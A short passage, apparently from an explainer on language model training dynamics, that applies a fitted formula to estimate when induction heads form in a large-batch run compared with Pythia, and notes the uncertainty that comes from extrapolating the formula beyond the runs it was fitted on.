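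$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{4{,}096^{0.37} \times 8{,}192^{0.62}} \approx 99 \text{ steps}$$

or 3.3 billion tokens, compared with about 0.8 billion for Pythia. But the researchers fitted the formula to runs with at most 2 million tokens per step, and this run has 34 million. They also found that, at a fixed context size, increasing the batch beyond 128 sequences made less difference to the number of steps. If the heads needed about 400 steps, as the formula predicts for Pythia, they would begin to form at 13 billion tokens instead. A laboratory could find out which estimate is closer by running the prefix-matching test on a few early checkpoints, provided it had saved them before step 400.
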